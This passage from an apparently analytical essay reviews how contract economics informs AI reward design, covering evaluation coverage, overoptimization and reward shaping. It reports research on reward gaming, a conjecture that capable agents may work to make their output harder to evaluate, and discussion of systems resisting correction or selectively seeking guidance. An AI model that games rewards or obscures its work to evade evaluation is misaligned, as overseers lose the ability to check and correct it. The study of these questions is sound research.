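qualities to evaluate. Adding a tool takes a roughly fixed amount of work, but testing it with every existing tool takes more work each time. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls toward zero.

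This part of the argument follows from the axioms. Wang and Huang then conclude, citing Proposition 1, that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. But Proposition 1 shows only that the loss is positive, not how it changes with coverage. The table below assumes that one pair in five interacts and that developers can evaluate two qualities per tool. Its other assumptions are those of the square-root example.

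| Tools | Qualities | Share evaluated | Value lost, fixed evaluation weights | Value lost, rising evaluation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | all | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 2% | 1% | 73% |

If each evaluation weight stays at 1, the loss rises and then nearly disappears, because the agent spends most of its effort on qualities that compete only with one another. In the last column, the weight on each evaluated quality rises as coverage falls, which keeps the total evaluation weight equal to the total true weight. With these weights, the loss grows as Wang and Huang expect. Their conclusion is plausible for agents that people judge on a few test results, but it needs this extra assumption.

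They also consider the objection that a single score for the agent's whole performance could cover every interaction at once. They reply that such a score covers only one dimension and loses the most information. But the agent in their own model also maximizes a single total, and it would behave perfectly if that total weighted every quality correctly, no matter how few numbers it received.

The paper contains no experiments, but Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation omits. They also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents will put resources into making their work harder to evaluate, because honest work brings smaller and smaller gains. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this.

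### Merged outputs and shaped rewards

Two other papers from 2026 use agency models for more specific problems. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan ask when a designer gains by giving several copies of a model different instructions and merging their answers. For example, a designer who wants a reading list with a certain mix of topics may be able to describe those topics only loosely in a prompt. She can ask each of two copies to focus on a different topic, then combine their lists. The analysis builds on Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2020) model of how people respond to an algorithm that classifies them, either by really improving or by gaming it.

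Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that merging answers from separate copies can help only if it does at least one of three things: produce an output that no single copy could, cover more kinds of content than any one answer, or move the result away from a limit that constrained the separate answers. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's advice to divide tasks between agents. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan cite the 1991 paper on how tasks interact in an agent's costs, but they give a different reason for dividing the work. Holmström and Milgrom do it to protect the tasks nobody can measure, whereas the designer in Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's model does it because no single instruction would produce the mix she wants.

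The second paper is by Wang and colleagues (a different Wang), whose political example appeared in the last section. They treat reward design as a game in which the designer first chooses a reward and the language model then responds. An appendix matches the parts of this game to those of a contract. The model's answer is the outcome, the reward is the payment, and the cap on rewards is a limit on payments. They cite Holmström's 1979 paper on moral hazard, but not the 1991 paper or Baker.

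They tested a smoothed version of their rule on two open models. GPT-4 judged answers from the smoothed rule to be at least as good as those from the unmodified rewards about 67% of the time. Ties count as successes, so a method that made no difference would score above 50%. The rule also achieved the highest average reward in each of their main comparisons, but the reward model that guided the answers also scored them. In a separate check, they scored the answers with a different reward model.

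### The questions that the maxims left open

Holmström and Milgrom explained when rewarding one task harms another, which Kerr and Goodhart had not. The effect depends on whether effort on the first task makes effort on the second harder or easier to supply. AI researchers have mostly used the case where it becomes harder, and some of them reached it independently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that all attributes compete for resources, and Wang and Huang assume a fixed budget of effort. Wang and Huang allow that work on an evaluated quality might also improve an omitted one, but only as a way to reduce the loss. Yet in Pan and colleagues' Atari experiment, the unrewarded game score rose as larger networks optimized a flawed reward. A designer who assumed that tasks always compete might weaken a reward that was also improving an unrewarded task.

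AI researchers have gone further than economists in studying how the loss changes as incentives get stronger, with little help from economics. Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true reward directly, and Kwa and colleagues showed how the outcome depends on extreme errors. Marklund and colleagues found that moderately limiting an agent's capabilities can both prevent catastrophe and produce value. This resembles the case for a moderate bonus, but their argument is about how much information a reward must contain, not about the cost of effort. Economists had less reason to study what happens beyond the peak, because the principals in their models choose the best incentive.

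The economists' most distinctive answer is that it can be best not to reward a measured task at all, even when the task is valuable and the measure is perfect. Goodhart's law is about measures that stop working, so it gives no reason to ignore one that still works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explicitly passed the economists' advice on to AI researchers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue for switching a robot off for a different reason, which is to guard against the worst outcome. Li and colleagues' experiments come closer to the economists' point, because their models solved far more problems without a reward for brevity than with one. The experiments don't quite match the contractor's case, though, because the neglected task, getting the right answer, had its own reward.

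For cases where nobody can improve the measure, economists proposed fixed pay, restrictions on other activities, ownership and divided jobs. AI researchers found their own versions of several of these, mostly without using the economics. The economists' more precise results have been used less. For example, Holmström and Milgrom's rule that an agent with weaker incentives should have less freedom could guide decisions about which tools to give an AI agent, but none of the AI papers discussed here applies it.

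Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggested two economic ideas for research on AI systems that might resist correction. The first comes from a model by Aghion and Tirole, in which an agent has less reason to learn about its surroundings if its principal knows enough to overrule it, so the principal may gain by staying uninformed. This suggests that close oversight of an AI system could have a drawback. The second is that a system loses more from being overruled when its aims are further from its designer's, so willingness to ask for guidance might be a sign of good aims. They note a weakness, since a system could ask only about matters on which it already agreed with its designer.

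### Substance or vocabulary?

There is a strong case that economics supplied only vocabulary and respectability. AI researchers could prove their main theorems without it, and they measured overoptimization with their own methods. They already accepted the main conclusion of Wang and Huang's paper, the most direct application of the economics, and the paper's newer claims need correction. Wang and colleagues are sympathetic to the economics, but they describe Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as "mostly a conceptual framework".

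*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, by Stańczak, Meade and colleagues including Gillian Hadfield (2025), takes little from the economics of contracts. They define a contract as an action paired with a reward, and write that a language model implicitly accepts or rejects the contract a user proposes. Rejection means the model doesn't converge on the desired output. In the Holmström–Milgrom model, the teacher's ability to refuse the job determines her salary, but a language model that fails to learn hasn't refused anything. Stańczak and colleagues deliberately leave out technical details. Their proposals draw on social norms, economics and law, and developers could discuss most of them without mentioning contracts.

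The economics arguably added most to the question of how to choose a reward. AI researchers knew from examples like the boat race that a flawed reward could produce bad behaviour, and the natural response was to make the reward match the true objective more closely. Holmström and Milgrom treated the reward as a choice separate from the true objective, which the principal should judge only by the behaviour it produces. She may do better to pay less than a task is worth, or nothing, even if she knows its exact value. The same reasoning can apply to a language model. In the political example, rewards that exaggerated the user's preference served that user better than rewards that matched it.

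This adds something to Goodhart's law, and Wang and colleagues knew the economic literature when they derived their rule. But they could have derived it from the penalty formula alone. The case that economics contributed would be much stronger if a developer had used the multitask model to decide which reward to weaken or drop, and the trained system had improved as predicted.
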